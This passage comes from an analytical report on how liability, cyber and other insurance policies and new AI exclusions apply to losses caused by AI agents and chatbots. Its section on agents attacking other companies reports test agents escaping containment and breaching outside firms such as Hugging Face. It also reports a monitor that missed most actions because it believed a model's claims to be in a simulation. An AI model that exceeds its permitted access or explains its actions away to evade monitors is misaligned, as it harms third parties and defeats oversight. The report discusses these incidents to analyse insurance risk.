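The judge applied California law, under which a court first checks whether the complaints allege anything other than strictly deliberate conduct by the policyholder. If they do not, the court checks whether they describe some "additional, unexpected, independent, and unforeseen happening" that may have produced the harm. The insurer must defend the policyholder unless the answer to both questions is no.

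At the first step, the judge found that Meta's alleged design choices were voluntary business decisions. California courts look at whether the act was deliberate, not whether the harm was, so it did not matter that Meta had not meant to hurt anyone or that some plaintiffs called the conduct negligent. The judge cited cases in which landowners hired contractors to cut trees on land the landowners wrongly believed was theirs. The mistake did not make the cutting an accident, because the contractors did what they set out to do. Damage from a contractor dropping a chainsaw would have been an accident, but the judge found nothing comparable in the complaints against Meta.

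At the second step, Meta argued that it had not foreseen the injuries and that much of the harmful content came from users. The judge replied that such injuries did not happen by chance if Meta had built its platforms to maximise children's engagement, and that the platforms depended on users' content. He relied on a ruling that an opioid distributor could not treat addiction as an unforeseen result of its sales methods.

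Meta had cited a California Supreme Court decision, *Ledesma*, about an employer accused of negligently hiring a man who sexually assaulted a child. That court treated the assault as an accident from the employer's point of view. Judge Rennie thought Meta's case was closer to the opioid case.

### The limits of the Meta ruling and the appeal

The ruling concerns the duty to defend and rests on what the complaints alleged. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta negligent in one of the underlying cases, and Meta asked the Delaware judge to reconsider. He refused in May, explaining in the Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026) that a company can be negligent without causing an "accident" in the insurance sense. He also stressed that he had made no finding about Meta's actual intent. He did not decide whether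 the insurers must pay any damages, although a policyholder with no right to a defence seldom has a right to payment.

The order allowed Meta to appeal, and Meta did so on 11 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026). The appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court appears to be pending still. Law360's *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight* reports that Google has won the right to argue a similar dispute in a California state court, so California judges may interpret their own state's law on the same kind of claim.

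Lawyers have criticised the decision. Malone and O'Neill (2026), in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*, call it potentially troubling for policyholders. Barnes & Thornburg points out that most courts count a deliberate act as an accident if its result was unexpected and unintended. The firm sees no clear reason to treat software design differently from the design of any other product.

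This second objection has force. A ladder manufacturer also chooses its design deliberately, yet general liability insurance normally covers injuries from faulty ladders. The second step of the California test may preserve the manufacturer's coverage if nobody foresaw that the ladder would break. But the more widely known a product's dangers are, the less that step helps.

The decision could affect many other companies because claims about product design are becoming more common. Recamara (2026) reports in *Meta's insurers already won't defend it* that insurers are now considering whether claims over addictive design can ever count as accidents.

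### Whether an agent's mistake is an accident

The AI product most like Meta's platforms is a chatbot built to keep people talking. Ryan and colleagues, writing before the ruling, considered claims that chatbots had contributed to users' delusions. They thought most AI companies would neither expect nor intend such harm. They were less confident about engagement-focused products for children or mental-health patients, especially where a court considers what the company should have known as well as what it did know. The Meta ruling gives insurers a stronger argument in those cases.

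Losses caused by an agent's actions can be harder to classify. Suppose a property manager uses an agent designed to cut heating bills. On a freezing night, the agent turns off the heating in an empty flat, and a pipe bursts and floods the neighbours. The agent worked as designed, and nobody wanted a flood. Under Judge Rennie's reasoning, the insurer could argue that the manager deliberately used a system that reduces heating and that burst pipes were a foreseeable result. In a state where the test is whether the policyholder expected the damage, the flood would probably count as an accident.

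Now suppose the manager tells the agent to update a tenant's phone number, and the agent shuts down the boiler while trying to clear an error message. Nobody decided to reduce the heating. This looks much more like the dropped chainsaw, and the manager would have a good argument even in California. The manager could also cite *Ledesma* and compare the agent to an employee who did something his employer did not foresee. A court might reject the comparison because an employee makes independent choices, and software has no settled equivalent.

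The Meta ruling therefore threatens coverage more when an agent does its intended job with harmful side effects than when it does something nobody asked for. Publicity may narrow this difference, because after several widely reported deletions, a company that gives an agent unrestricted access will find it harder to call the next one unforeseen. People who sue a company for negligence usually have to show that the harm was foreseeable, and that allegation may also help the company's insurer avoid paying.

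### When an agent attacks another company

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside companies without direct human instruction. Claims Journal said in August that no damage had been reported from the incidents, so they matter to insurers mainly for what they suggest about a more expensive attack.

In July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. These figures come from a later lawsuit, which Xinhua described in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets. According to KQED, OpenAI had told its models to hack as part of a test, but not to break into another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to the test.

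Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests run by an outside partner. *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away* (Hinton, 2026) reports that in one of them, a Claude model entered an unrelated company's live database.

The victim's own cyber policy is the most likely to respond. For Hugging Face, an outsider broke in with stolen credentials, which is unauthorised access by any ordinary definition. An insurer could object if its policy requires a malicious act or a human attacker. Hugging Face's chief executive has said there was no malicious intent, and insurers are still debating whether autonomous AI fits their definitions of an attacker. The victim should usually win unless the policy explicitly requires one of these, because courts read ambiguous terms against the insurer. The victim's deductible may still be larger than the cost of investigating a brief intrusion. If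 the insurer pays, it can try to recover the money from the developer.

The developer's insurance is less certain to respond. Many cyber policies include network security liability cover, which typically applies when a failure of the policyholder's security allows an attack on someone else. A test environment that fails to contain an agent might count as such a failure. But the lawyer Erin Kenneally, quoted by Hinton, asked in 2025 whether this cover would apply when a company's own AI agents gain unauthorised access, and insurers have given no general answer.

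A technology policy might not help the developer either, because an internal test is not a service to a customer. If an outside partner runs the test as a paid service, the partner's technology policy is more likely to cover the loss. General liability insurance is unlikely to pay either company, since copied data is not damaged property.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI told Boone that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified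 (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which concerns harm to rights a community shares. Bonta wants restitution, the surrender of profits, court orders to change OpenAI's practices, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

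Insurers are likely to pay little of this. Section 533.5 of California's Insurance Code bars them from paying fines, penalties or restitution when the attorney general sues under that law, and from defending those claims. Insurers would probably also argue that court orders and surrendered profits are not damages. Coverage for the public nuisance claim is more open to dispute, but insurers could use the complaint to contest that too. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is the kind of allegation that counted against Meta.

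### AXA XL's four loss scenarios

Insurers have been reluctant to say which policy covers which AI loss. In September 2026, the insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM described four scenarios that would involve different policies: a deepfake payment fraud, an AI-related data breach, a faulty AI output that costs a third party money, and an outage at an important AI provider. Their report does not name the policy for each scenario, as Hinton points out in his article about it.

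Crime insurance would likely respond to the fraud, cyber insurance to the breach, and technology or professional liability insurance to the faulty output. An outage could fall under the part of a cyber policy that covers income lost when a supplier fails. A mistaken deletion like PocketOS's does not fit neatly into any of these four categories of loss, because nobody stole money or exposed records, the AI provider stayed online, and the harm came from an action rather than a faulty answer.

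AXA XL and S-RM also warn that ordinary computer logs may not show what an AI system did. They recommend keeping records of prompts, responses and the commands an agent sends to other software. Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents shows why the commands matter most. An automated monitor that could read the model's written reasoning flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A claims handler deciding whether access was unauthorised should be similarly wary of an agent's explanation.

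### The PocketOS loss under each policy

The table applies these triggers to the hypothetical $2 million version of the PocketOS deletion, before taking any AI exclusion into account. It is based on typical US policy wording, so the result under a particular policy could differ.

| Policy | Deployer's own loss ($1 million) | Customers' claims ($1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Possible, if the deletion counts as unauthorised access or the policy covers system failures and hosted data | Doubtful, because no outsider broke in and no personal information leaked |
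| Technology errors and omissions | No, unless the policy also includes first-party cyber cover | Likely, because an error made the deployer's software fail its customers |
| General liability | No, because it covers only claims by others | Unlikely, because data is not tangible property |
| Crime | Unlikely, because nobody stole anything | No |
| Property | Unlikely, because no equipment suffered damage | No |
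| Directors' and officers' | No | Unlikely, although it might cover a suit by investors over how the company's leaders managed the risk |

A deployer with both cyber and technology cover could therefore recover much of the $2 million, less its deductibles. A deployer with only general liability and property insurance would probably recover nothing. The real incident lasted a weekend and ended with the data restored, so the income the deployer lost after the waiting period might barely have exceeded the deductible.

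The rental businesses could also claim on their own insurance. Some cyber policies cover income lost when a technology supplier's system fails, so a rental business with that cover could claim without proving that the deployer was at fault. Its insurer could then seek to recover the money from the deployer, whose technology policy might pay.

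## Reading an AI exclusion

An AI exclusion can remove cover that a cyber, technology or liability policy would otherwise provide. Whether it applies depends on the technology involved, so a policy can cover one injury but exclude an identical one that AI contributed to.

AI exclusions vary widely in how much cover they remove. To compare them, a reader needs to check how each one defines AI, what link it requires between AI and the loss, whose use of AI counts, and which harms it excludes.

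### The main forms

The best-known wording comes from ISO, a Verisk subsidiary. The trade publication PropertyCasualty360 reprints the three optional endorsements that ISO wrote for general liability insurance from January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some privacy violations. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from separate policies that cover harm caused by a company's sold products or finished work.

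The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader endorsement, PC 51380, in 2025. According to *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, a National Law Review article by the law firm Hunton, Berkley intended it for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability insurance. Fiduciary liability insurance covers people who manage employee benefit plans. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* reports similar wording in employment practices policies, which cover claims by workers and job applicants.

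The specimen Hopkins showed to the Lloyd's Market Association's wordings forum in April 2026 repeats Berkley's text almost word for word. Both are absolute AI exclusions, meaning they apply to any use of AI by anyone.

| Element | CG 40 47 | PC 51380 and the Lloyd's specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Generative AI: a system trained on data that can "create content or responses" | Any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
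| Linking words | "arising out of" | "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" |
| Whose use counts | No user mentioned | "any person or entity" |
| Harms removed | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Any loss from a claim against the policyholder |

Berkley's form lists violations of AI laws, and official demands that a company investigate or respond to AI risks, as separate grounds for exclusion, but the specimen places both under its heading for statements about AI. A policyholder could argue that the specimen excludes a violation only if it involves something the company said. That argument would seldom succeed, because the first part of the specimen's exclusion already applies to any use of AI.

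### Whether an agent counts as generative AI

Verisk's definition was plainly written with chatbots and image generators in mind, since its examples are text, images, audio, video and code. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* contrasts generative AI, which creates new content, with "regular" AI, which processes data and makes decisions. A policyholder could use that distinction to argue that the definition doesn't cover an agent that shuts down a boiler, because the agent made a decision and didn't create any content.

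This argument is weak for most current agents because the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it did in the incident. An agent built on a language model can write text and code, so it meets the definition even if the harm came from an action. Such an agent also acts by writing. In the PocketOS deletion, the model wrote a command and other software carried it out.

The policyholder has a better argument when the system cannot write anything. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a badly calibrated AI vision system that approves a run of defective products before anyone notices. Lyons uses the example to explain why insurers worry about AI, but the system may fall outside Verisk's definition if it only passes or rejects each item. The insurer could call each decision a "response", but then almost any system trained on data would be generative, and the word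 "generative" would add nothing to the exclusion. Courts generally try to give every word in a policy some effect, and they would interpret any real ambiguity against the insurer.

Some definitions make it easier for policyholders to argue that an exclusion does not apply. Hopkins quotes one from Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, that describes generative AI as creating content "in response to user prompts". Suppose an agent checks a company's servers every night and deletes the wrong files. The policyholder could argue that no user prompted it, and the insurer would answer that somebody wrote its standing instructions. Verisk's definition avoids this dispute because it does not mention prompts.

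Berkley's definition almost certainly covers AI agents. It includes "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments", such as deleting a database or turning off a boiler. The wording closely follows the European Union's AI Act but omits the Act's reference to autonomy, so it could also cover simpler tools, such as a spam filter trained on old emails.

Hunton, which represents policyholders, objects that the people who sell, buy and interpret insurance are not AI engineers and will disagree about what "infers" means. National Law Review therefore expects coverage disputes. The objection is strongest for ordinary business software that contains some machine learning, and it would not help a company whose language model had deleted its customers' records.

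### How closely AI must be linked to the loss

CG 40 47 excludes injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. US courts often read that phrase broadly, although states differ. The form does not require AI to be the main cause, and it makes no exception for work that a person checked.

Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* describes a structural failure caused partly by an error in an AI-assisted drawing. Gallagher, an insurance broker, warns that the insurer could rely on the exclusion even if the construction company's staff reviewed and approved the drawing. The company may have promised the building's owner that it would carry standard general liability insurance, and both may be unaware that the exclusion has removed part of that cover.

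The AI could be even further from the injury. A white paper by the law firm Reed Smith and Haven Safety AI considers companies that use AI to investigate workplace accidents. Suppose the AI misses a faulty machine guard, so nobody repairs it, and the machine injures a visiting contractor. The AI never controlled the machine, but the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of the mistaken investigation. Rosanes (2026) points out in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Haven sells an AI investigation tool, but the insurer's argument does not depend on whose tool the company used.

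Some exclusions use broader wording than "arising out of". Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI. They are lawyers for policyholders, and they call such language very broad. An insurer might say that it applies to an employee's own error in a report, even if the employee used a chatbot only to polish the text.

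### Whose use of AI counts

The same clause is also limited to the use of generative AI "by the insured", so a criminal's deepfake would not trigger it unless the company itself was using generative AI. An employee who uses a chatbot at work without permission would probably trigger it, because liability policies commonly treat employees as insured while they do their jobs. It is less clear whether the clause applies when an outside vendor uses AI on the company's behalf.

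Berkley's exclusion applies to the use of AI by "any person or entity", including suppliers, customers and criminals. It also expressly applies to a company's failure to detect content that someone else made with AI. A business that has never used AI could therefore lose cover for a fraud in which the fraudster used it.

Verisk's forms exclude harm arising out of the technology itself without specifying who used it, so the most natural reading includes AI used by a third party. A policyholder might argue that general liability insurance covers the policyholder's own operations and that the exclusion should therefore apply only to AI used in them, but the text contains no such limit.

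### Which harms lose their cover

CG 40 47 would make little difference in the hypothetical $2 million deletion because general liability insurance rarely covers lost data. An absolute exclusion on the deployer's technology policy would matter much more because that policy would otherwise probably cover the customers' $1 million in claims.

The absolute exclusions in Berkley's form and the specimen apply only to "Loss on account of any Claim made against any Insured". The deployer's own $1 million in lost income and costs for rebuilding records does not come from such a claim. If its technology policy also includes first-party cyber cover, this wording should leave that cover in place. An insurer could write a different clause to remove it.

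The two forms also exclude claims over a company's statements about AI, including its assessment of threats from competitors. Suppose a translation agency assures investors that AI will not hurt its sales, then loses half its customers to AI services. If investors sue, the agency's directors could lose coverage for the suit even though the agency never used AI. Hunton expects insurers to use the exclusion first against investor suits alleging "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates what its AI can do.

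### Five losses compared

The next table shows how the forms would apply to five losses if the agent, chatbot, hiring tool and robot all used models that can write text. In the deepfake example, a criminal imitates a client's voice and persuades an employee to send the client's money to the wrong account, and the client sues. The results are predictions based on the published wording, not court rulings.

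| Loss | CG 40 47 | CG 40 48 | CG 35 08 | PC 51380 and the specimen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database and customers sue | Little effect, because general liability rarely covers lost data | No effect | Little effect, for the same reason | Removes cover for the customers' claims |
| A chatbot gives a defamatory answer | Removes cover | Removes cover | No effect | Removes any cover the policy had for defamation |
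| A robot injures a visitor | Removes cover | No effect | Removes cover if the policyholder sold the robot | Little effect, because these policies usually exclude bodily injury |
| A biased hiring tool rejects an applicant, who sues | Little effect, because general liability seldom covers employment claims | Little effect, for the same reason | No effect | Removes cover if the employment practices policy has this wording |
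| A third party's deepfake leads to the loss of a client's money | Little effect, because general liability rarely covers stolen money | No effect | No effect | Removes cover for the client's claim |

Whether a robot counts as AI under an exclusion depends on its software. Verisk's definition covers a robot that takes spoken instructions through a language model, but not one that repeats a fixed sequence of movements. The second robot probably falls outside Berkley's definition too, because it infers nothing from its input.

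The relevant policy for biased hiring is employment practices insurance. The blog Policyholder Pulse cites *Mobley v. Workday*, a class action in California over alleged discrimination by AI hiring software. Fenwick notes that an employer may face such a claim even if it only used a vendor's tool. Without an exclusion, the claim is an ordinary discrimination case, and the employer's policy may well cover it. An absolute AI exclusion would remove that cover because the discrimination happened through AI.

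If a thief uses the deepfake to steal the company's own money, the main policy is crime insurance. Chubb tells risk managers that a payroll fraud using a deepfake voice "is still a crime loss". The forms in the table would not change that, because none of them applies to the company's own stolen money.

### Forms filed and approved

Reports about AI exclusions often don't distinguish between forms that insurers have filed with regulators, forms that regulators have approved, and forms that insurers have attached to policies. Licensed US insurers generally have to file new wording with each state where they want to use it. Some states must approve it before insurers can use it, while others let insurers use it once they have filed it.

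Filings for AI exclusions have grown quickly. By April 2026, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents, according to Rosanes. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

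The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that the company found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. The records came from the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota. Filings that supported the new exclusions peaked at 413 in February.

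These numbers count filing records, not customers with an exclusion. One insurer that files the same form in 20 states would presumably produce 20 records. A form "in force" is one the insurer may use, and it could be on thousands of policies or none. The headline that ISO's exclusion is "already on thousands of CGL policies" therefore goes beyond the evidence in the article, which cites the same 2,369 filing records.

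In April 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. The 80% figure is the share of requests approved, not the share of insurers or policies that exclude AI.

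### Forms attached to policies

There is little data on how many insurers use the exclusions. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management in 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, said in the same article that the number might not be known until policies came up for renewal. She expected rapid adoption but thought competition could hold some insurers back. Others might prefer to cover AI for a higher premium.

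Some early predictions of uptake look too high. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurance company Testudo, told Independent Agent before the forms took effect that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. His company sells cover to businesses whose existing policies exclude AI, so it stood to gain from that outcome. But Insurance Insider found slow uptake in June 2026, and in September *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies were still silent on AI.

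This evidence suggests that by mid-2026 many insurers had secured the right to exclude AI but had used it sparingly. That could change quickly, because an insurer with an approved form can add it to a policy at the next renewal. CSIS thinks exclusions could become the norm in the next round of renewals. Large brokers are likely to resist. In October, Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

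The filing counts also omit some restrictions. Trades Coverage searched filings by licensed insurers, but "surplus lines" insurers, which cover unusual or hard-to-place risks, generally do not have to file their policy wording. Independent Agent reports that some surplus lines insurers already use AI exclusions.

Insurers can also reduce cover without adding an exclusion. Fenwick describes this as "quiet" erosion through revised policy forms and narrower definitions. For example, an insurer could define the professional services it covers as work performed by people. A policyholder who searched the policy for "artificial intelligence" would find nothing, but a claim over an agent's advice might still fail. The policyholder could also carry the burden of proof.

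### A study of 55 AI threats and 26 insurance products

Leung and colleagues made the broadest attempt to map the market, comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. The threats include invented answers, hijacked agents and deepfake fraud. Of the 26 products and exclusions, fourteen expressly cover some AI risk, six are existing types of insurance such as cyber and crime, and six are exclusions or expected exclusions.

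This produced 1,430 combinations. For each one, three people separately judged from public material whether the product covered the threat or excluded it, or whether the material left this unclear. They used AI models to find sources and check consistency but made the final decisions themselves. When discussion could not settle a disagreement, they chose the more cautious classification.

| Position | Combinations | Share of all 1,430 | Share of the 461 with a position |
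|---|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| Not applicable or no public position | 969 | 67.8% | — |

The study measures what insurers claim in public, so it doesn't show that they cover about half of AI threats. A product page that named "hallucination" as covered was enough to count. Leung and colleagues say that requiring evidence from policy wording would produce far fewer covered combinations.

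The choice of products also affects the totals. More than half of the 26 entries are products that advertise AI cover, and a small specialist policy counts as much as the whole category of standard cyber insurance. The totals are therefore a poor guide to the cover a typical business has, but they are more useful for finding gaps. For instance, no product expressly covers losses from "shadow AI" (employees' unapproved use of AI tools), and several exclusions apply to it.

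The study counts 39 threats excluded by Berkley's PC 51380 but only three by Verisk's forms. Berkley's form is broader, but much of the gap arises because the study counts only the threats that Verisk's wording most directly captures. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that a broad reading of "arising out of" would exclude many more. For example, almost anything an agent built on a language model does could arise out of generative AI.

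### Sublimits for particular AI losses

Some insurers cap what they pay for AI losses instead of excluding them. Life Insurance International summarises an April 2026 Financial Times report on new cyber wording from QBE and Beazley. QBE's wording covers "LLMjacking", in which criminals gain access to a company's AI models and use them without paying. A policy with a $5 million limit would pay about $250,000 for losses of this kind. Beazley had drafted limits on AI losses connected with regulatory breaches, but said no active policy included them.

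The report put both insurers' caps at roughly 10% of the policy's overall value, although the QBE example works out at 5%. QBE also caps cover for fines under the EU's AI Act at 2.5% of the policy limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*. On a $5 million policy, that would be $125,000.

Whether a sublimit helps the policyholder depends on what the policy covered before. The broker Assured (2026) argues that most cyber policies did not expressly cover LLMjacking, so QBE's wording gives customers more certainty of being paid. Assured also knew of no cyber claim that an insurer had denied because AI was involved. Other brokers and lawyers told the Financial Times they feared that insurers would extend these sublimits to more kinds of AI loss.

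Assured arranges cyber insurance, so it has a reason to present it favourably, but its argument is sound if the old policy would have paid nothing. If the old policy's general wording would have covered a $2 million bill for stolen AI use, the same sublimit would cost the policyholder up to $1.75 million. A buyer can reduce that risk by asking the insurer to state that the sublimit adds to existing cover rather than replacing it.

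Whether a sublimit applies also depends on how it defines the capped loss. An LLMjacking sublimit should not apply when an agent deletes a database, because nobody stole access to the model. A sublimit for any loss "arising out of AI" would apply, and it could reduce what the policy's system failure cover would otherwise have paid in full.

### Exclusions for events that affect many customers

An AI failure can lead to many claims under one policy or to claims under many policies, and insurers have to handle the two differently. In Lyons's example, one manufacturer's faulty inspection system causes thousands of claims over identical defective products, and the manufacturer's policy limit usually caps what its insurer pays. A faulty foundation model can cause losses at many businesses, each with its own policy. No single limit caps those losses, so the total can grow far beyond what insurers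 planned for.

Some exclusions target this second problem. Tom's Hardware reports that Chubb agreed to cover some AI risks but excluded "widespread" incidents, in which one failure affects many customers at once. This is narrower than an absolute exclusion because it still covers mistakes confined to one company. But it can remove cover from a business that simply chose a popular AI provider.

In a hypothetical case, two companies each lose $2 million when an agent deletes their data. The first gave its agent too much access. The second set careful limits, but a faulty update from the model's developer caused agents at thousands of companies to ignore such limits. A "widespread" exclusion could leave the first company insured and the second without cover. The second company might not know at first that the exclusion applied, because that would depend on what happened to other businesses.

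An exclusion for widespread events needs to specify how many companies must be affected, whether they must share a model, a version of it, or only a similar fault, and who decides whether an event qualifies. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses many insurers would face from a foundation model failure, so a company with this exclusion may have trouble finding another insurer to cover the risk.

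## Deciding whether an exclusion applies to a particular loss

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on an AI exclusion. SDV lists the scope of the new generative AI exclusion among the questions courts have yet to answer. Lawyers will argue from older cases about asbestos, cars, bombs and pesticides. Those cases show how courts read exclusions, but applying them to AI agents involves predicting how courts will rule.

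### How much connection "arising out of" requires

Most AI exclusions remove coverage for losses "arising out of" AI. Most US courts read that phrase as requiring less than "proximate cause", a common legal test that roughly means a cause important enough to carry legal responsibility for the loss. *Arising out of how strong is the connection*, from the insurance reference publisher IRMI, quotes the majority rule that the phrase needs only "some causal connection". Courts disagree about whether the phrase is clear. According to PropertyCasualty360's *"Arising out of" Means What?* (2015), a federal appeals court called it "very broad and vague" in 1967, while Florida's Supreme Court found it unambiguous in 2005.

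The case most useful to insurers concerns an exclusion for losses "arising out of asbestos". General Refractories made heat-resistant products, some containing asbestos, and faced about 31,440 lawsuits. It argued that "asbestos" in the exclusion meant only the raw mineral, which it had never mined or processed. The trial judge found the word ambiguous and ruled for General Refractories, which was due $21 million plus about $15 million in interest.

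The federal appeals court reversed that decision. In *General Refractories Company v. First State Insurance Co*, Judge Vanaskie (2017) explained that under Pennsylvania law "arising out of" requires only "but for" causation, meaning that the loss would not have happened without the excluded thing. It therefore didn't matter whether "asbestos" meant only the raw mineral, because nobody would have become ill if that mineral had not gone into the products.

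An insurer could use the same reasoning against a company that says its agent is a finished software product rather than "generative AI". If the loss would not have happened without the language model the agent runs on, the distinction makes no difference under Pennsylvania law.

New York courts also apply a "but for" test to these exclusions, under which a claim is excluded if it would not have arisen without the excluded conduct. Insurers can meet this test easily, but it should not exclude a claim over a consultant's own wrong figure in a report that a chatbot only polished, because the client would have received that figure anyway.

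Taken literally, though, the test can reach very remote causes. If the client hired the consultant only because of an AI-written advertisement, the client would not have suffered the loss without AI. Some states would reject that argument. PropertyCasualty360's *"Arising out Of" Issues* (2016) describes a decision under Massachusetts law, which treats the phrase as broader than proximate cause but not broad enough to include every circumstance necessary for the injury to happen.

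New Jersey requires a "substantial nexus". In a case described in PropertyCasualty360's *Auto Coverage, Homeowners Coverage, and "Arising Out Of" Dispute* (2010), a man slipped on an icy driveway and struck a jack that someone was using to change a truck's tyre. The state's Supreme Court held that the ice had caused the injuries and that the jack was incidental. A policyholder could argue that the AI-written advertisement, like the jack, was incidental.

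California courts read "arising out of" broadly when the phrase grants cover, but Daily Journal's *Court split 'arising out of' insurance policy exclusions* (2016) reported that those courts disagreed about its meaning in exclusions. The same AI exclusion could therefore remove more cover in Philadelphia than in Boston or Los Angeles.

### When AI is one cause among several

Agent failures often have several causes. In the hypothetical $2 million deletion, the agent sent the command, but the deployer lacked a backup that could survive it. If the policy covers one cause and excludes another, whether the loss is covered depends on the type of insurance and the governing law.

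For a policyholder's own losses, many US states look for the "efficient proximate cause", meaning the most important cause. The Supreme Court of California confirmed in 1989 that this rule governs claims for damage to the policyholder's property. According to the law firm Robins Kaplan, the policy pays only if the efficient proximate cause is covered.

Suppose a power surge damages part of a database, and an agent trying to repair it deletes the rest. The policyholder would argue that the surge was the main cause, and the insurer would argue that the agent was. The insurer would probably have the better argument if the surge had damaged only a few records. In the $2 million case, the agent's command is more clearly the main cause, so an AI exclusion would probably defeat the deployer's claim for its own $1 million.

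California treats liability insurance more generously. In *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Partridge*, Justice Tobriner (1973) described a man who had filed down his pistol's trigger mechanism so it would fire at a light touch. While he was driving off the road at night, chasing a jackrabbit, his car hit a bump and the gun went off, paralysing his passenger. His homeowner's policy excluded injuries "arising out of" the use of a motor vehicle.

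The court held that the homeowner's policy covered the injury anyway. The man had been negligent both in altering the gun and in driving. Altering the gun was enough to make him liable, independently of his use of the car. The court imagined that he had instead lent the gun to a friend who then drove carelessly. The policy would plainly have covered the gun's owner in that case, and the court saw no reason for the result to change because one person had made both mistakes.

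The deployer in the $2 million case could compare its missing backup to the altered gun. Without a backup, a flood or a failed disk could have caused the same loss with no AI involved. The insurer would answer that the second mistake must be an independent cause. In later California cases about children struck by cars, insurers have successfully argued that a relative's failure to watch the child was not an independent cause, because it did no harm without the car. The missing backup likewise did no harm until the agent deleted the database. In California, the deployer has a reasonable but uncertain argument that its policy covers customers' claims.

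Other courts are less receptive to this argument. In a case that reached the Eighth Circuit (2023), a US federal appeals court, a gunman who shot a patron also hit a bystander. The policy excluded injuries arising out of assault and battery, and the trial judge rejected the bystander's argument that negligence, not the assault, had caused her injury. An insurer could similarly argue that poor supervision of an agent is not a cause separate from the agent's mistake.

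### Clauses that apply whatever else contributed

Insurers word some exclusions to avoid this debate. These exclude any loss that the excluded event causes "directly or indirectly", regardless of any other cause that contributes at the same time or in any sequence. US lawyers call them anti-concurrent causation clauses. Many states enforce them in property policies, but a few, including California, do not let them override the efficient proximate cause rule.

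California courts' reluctance goes back at least to a 1945 case that Tobriner discusses. A man with debilitating cancer died in a fire, and his accident insurance excluded death caused "wholly or partly, directly or indirectly" by disease. The insurer argued that a healthy man would have escaped. The court still allowed the claim, because the fire had set in motion the events that led to his death.

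The linking words in Verisk's CG 40 47 and Berkley's absolute exclusion contain no such phrase, so a policyholder can argue that the insurer could have added one if it wanted to exclude losses with several causes. That argument is stronger in California than in Pennsylvania, where "arising out of" already reaches most losses that would not have happened without AI. Buyers still have reason to check for the phrase at renewal, because in states that enforce it, the phrase could defeat an argument based on Partridge.

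### English law and the wartime bomb

English courts usually look for the proximate cause too, but they accept that a loss can have more than one. The leading modern decision is the UK Supreme Court's *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), a test case about income that businesses lost in the COVID-19 pandemic. Some policies covered losses resulting from cases of a disease near the business, typically within 25 miles. Insurers argued that the government would have imposed its restrictions even without the local cases, so those cases had not caused the loss.

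The court rejected that argument. The government had acted because of all the cases in the country, and each was an equally effective cause even though none was necessary or sufficient by itself. A business only had to show that at least one case had occurred within the radius when the government acted.

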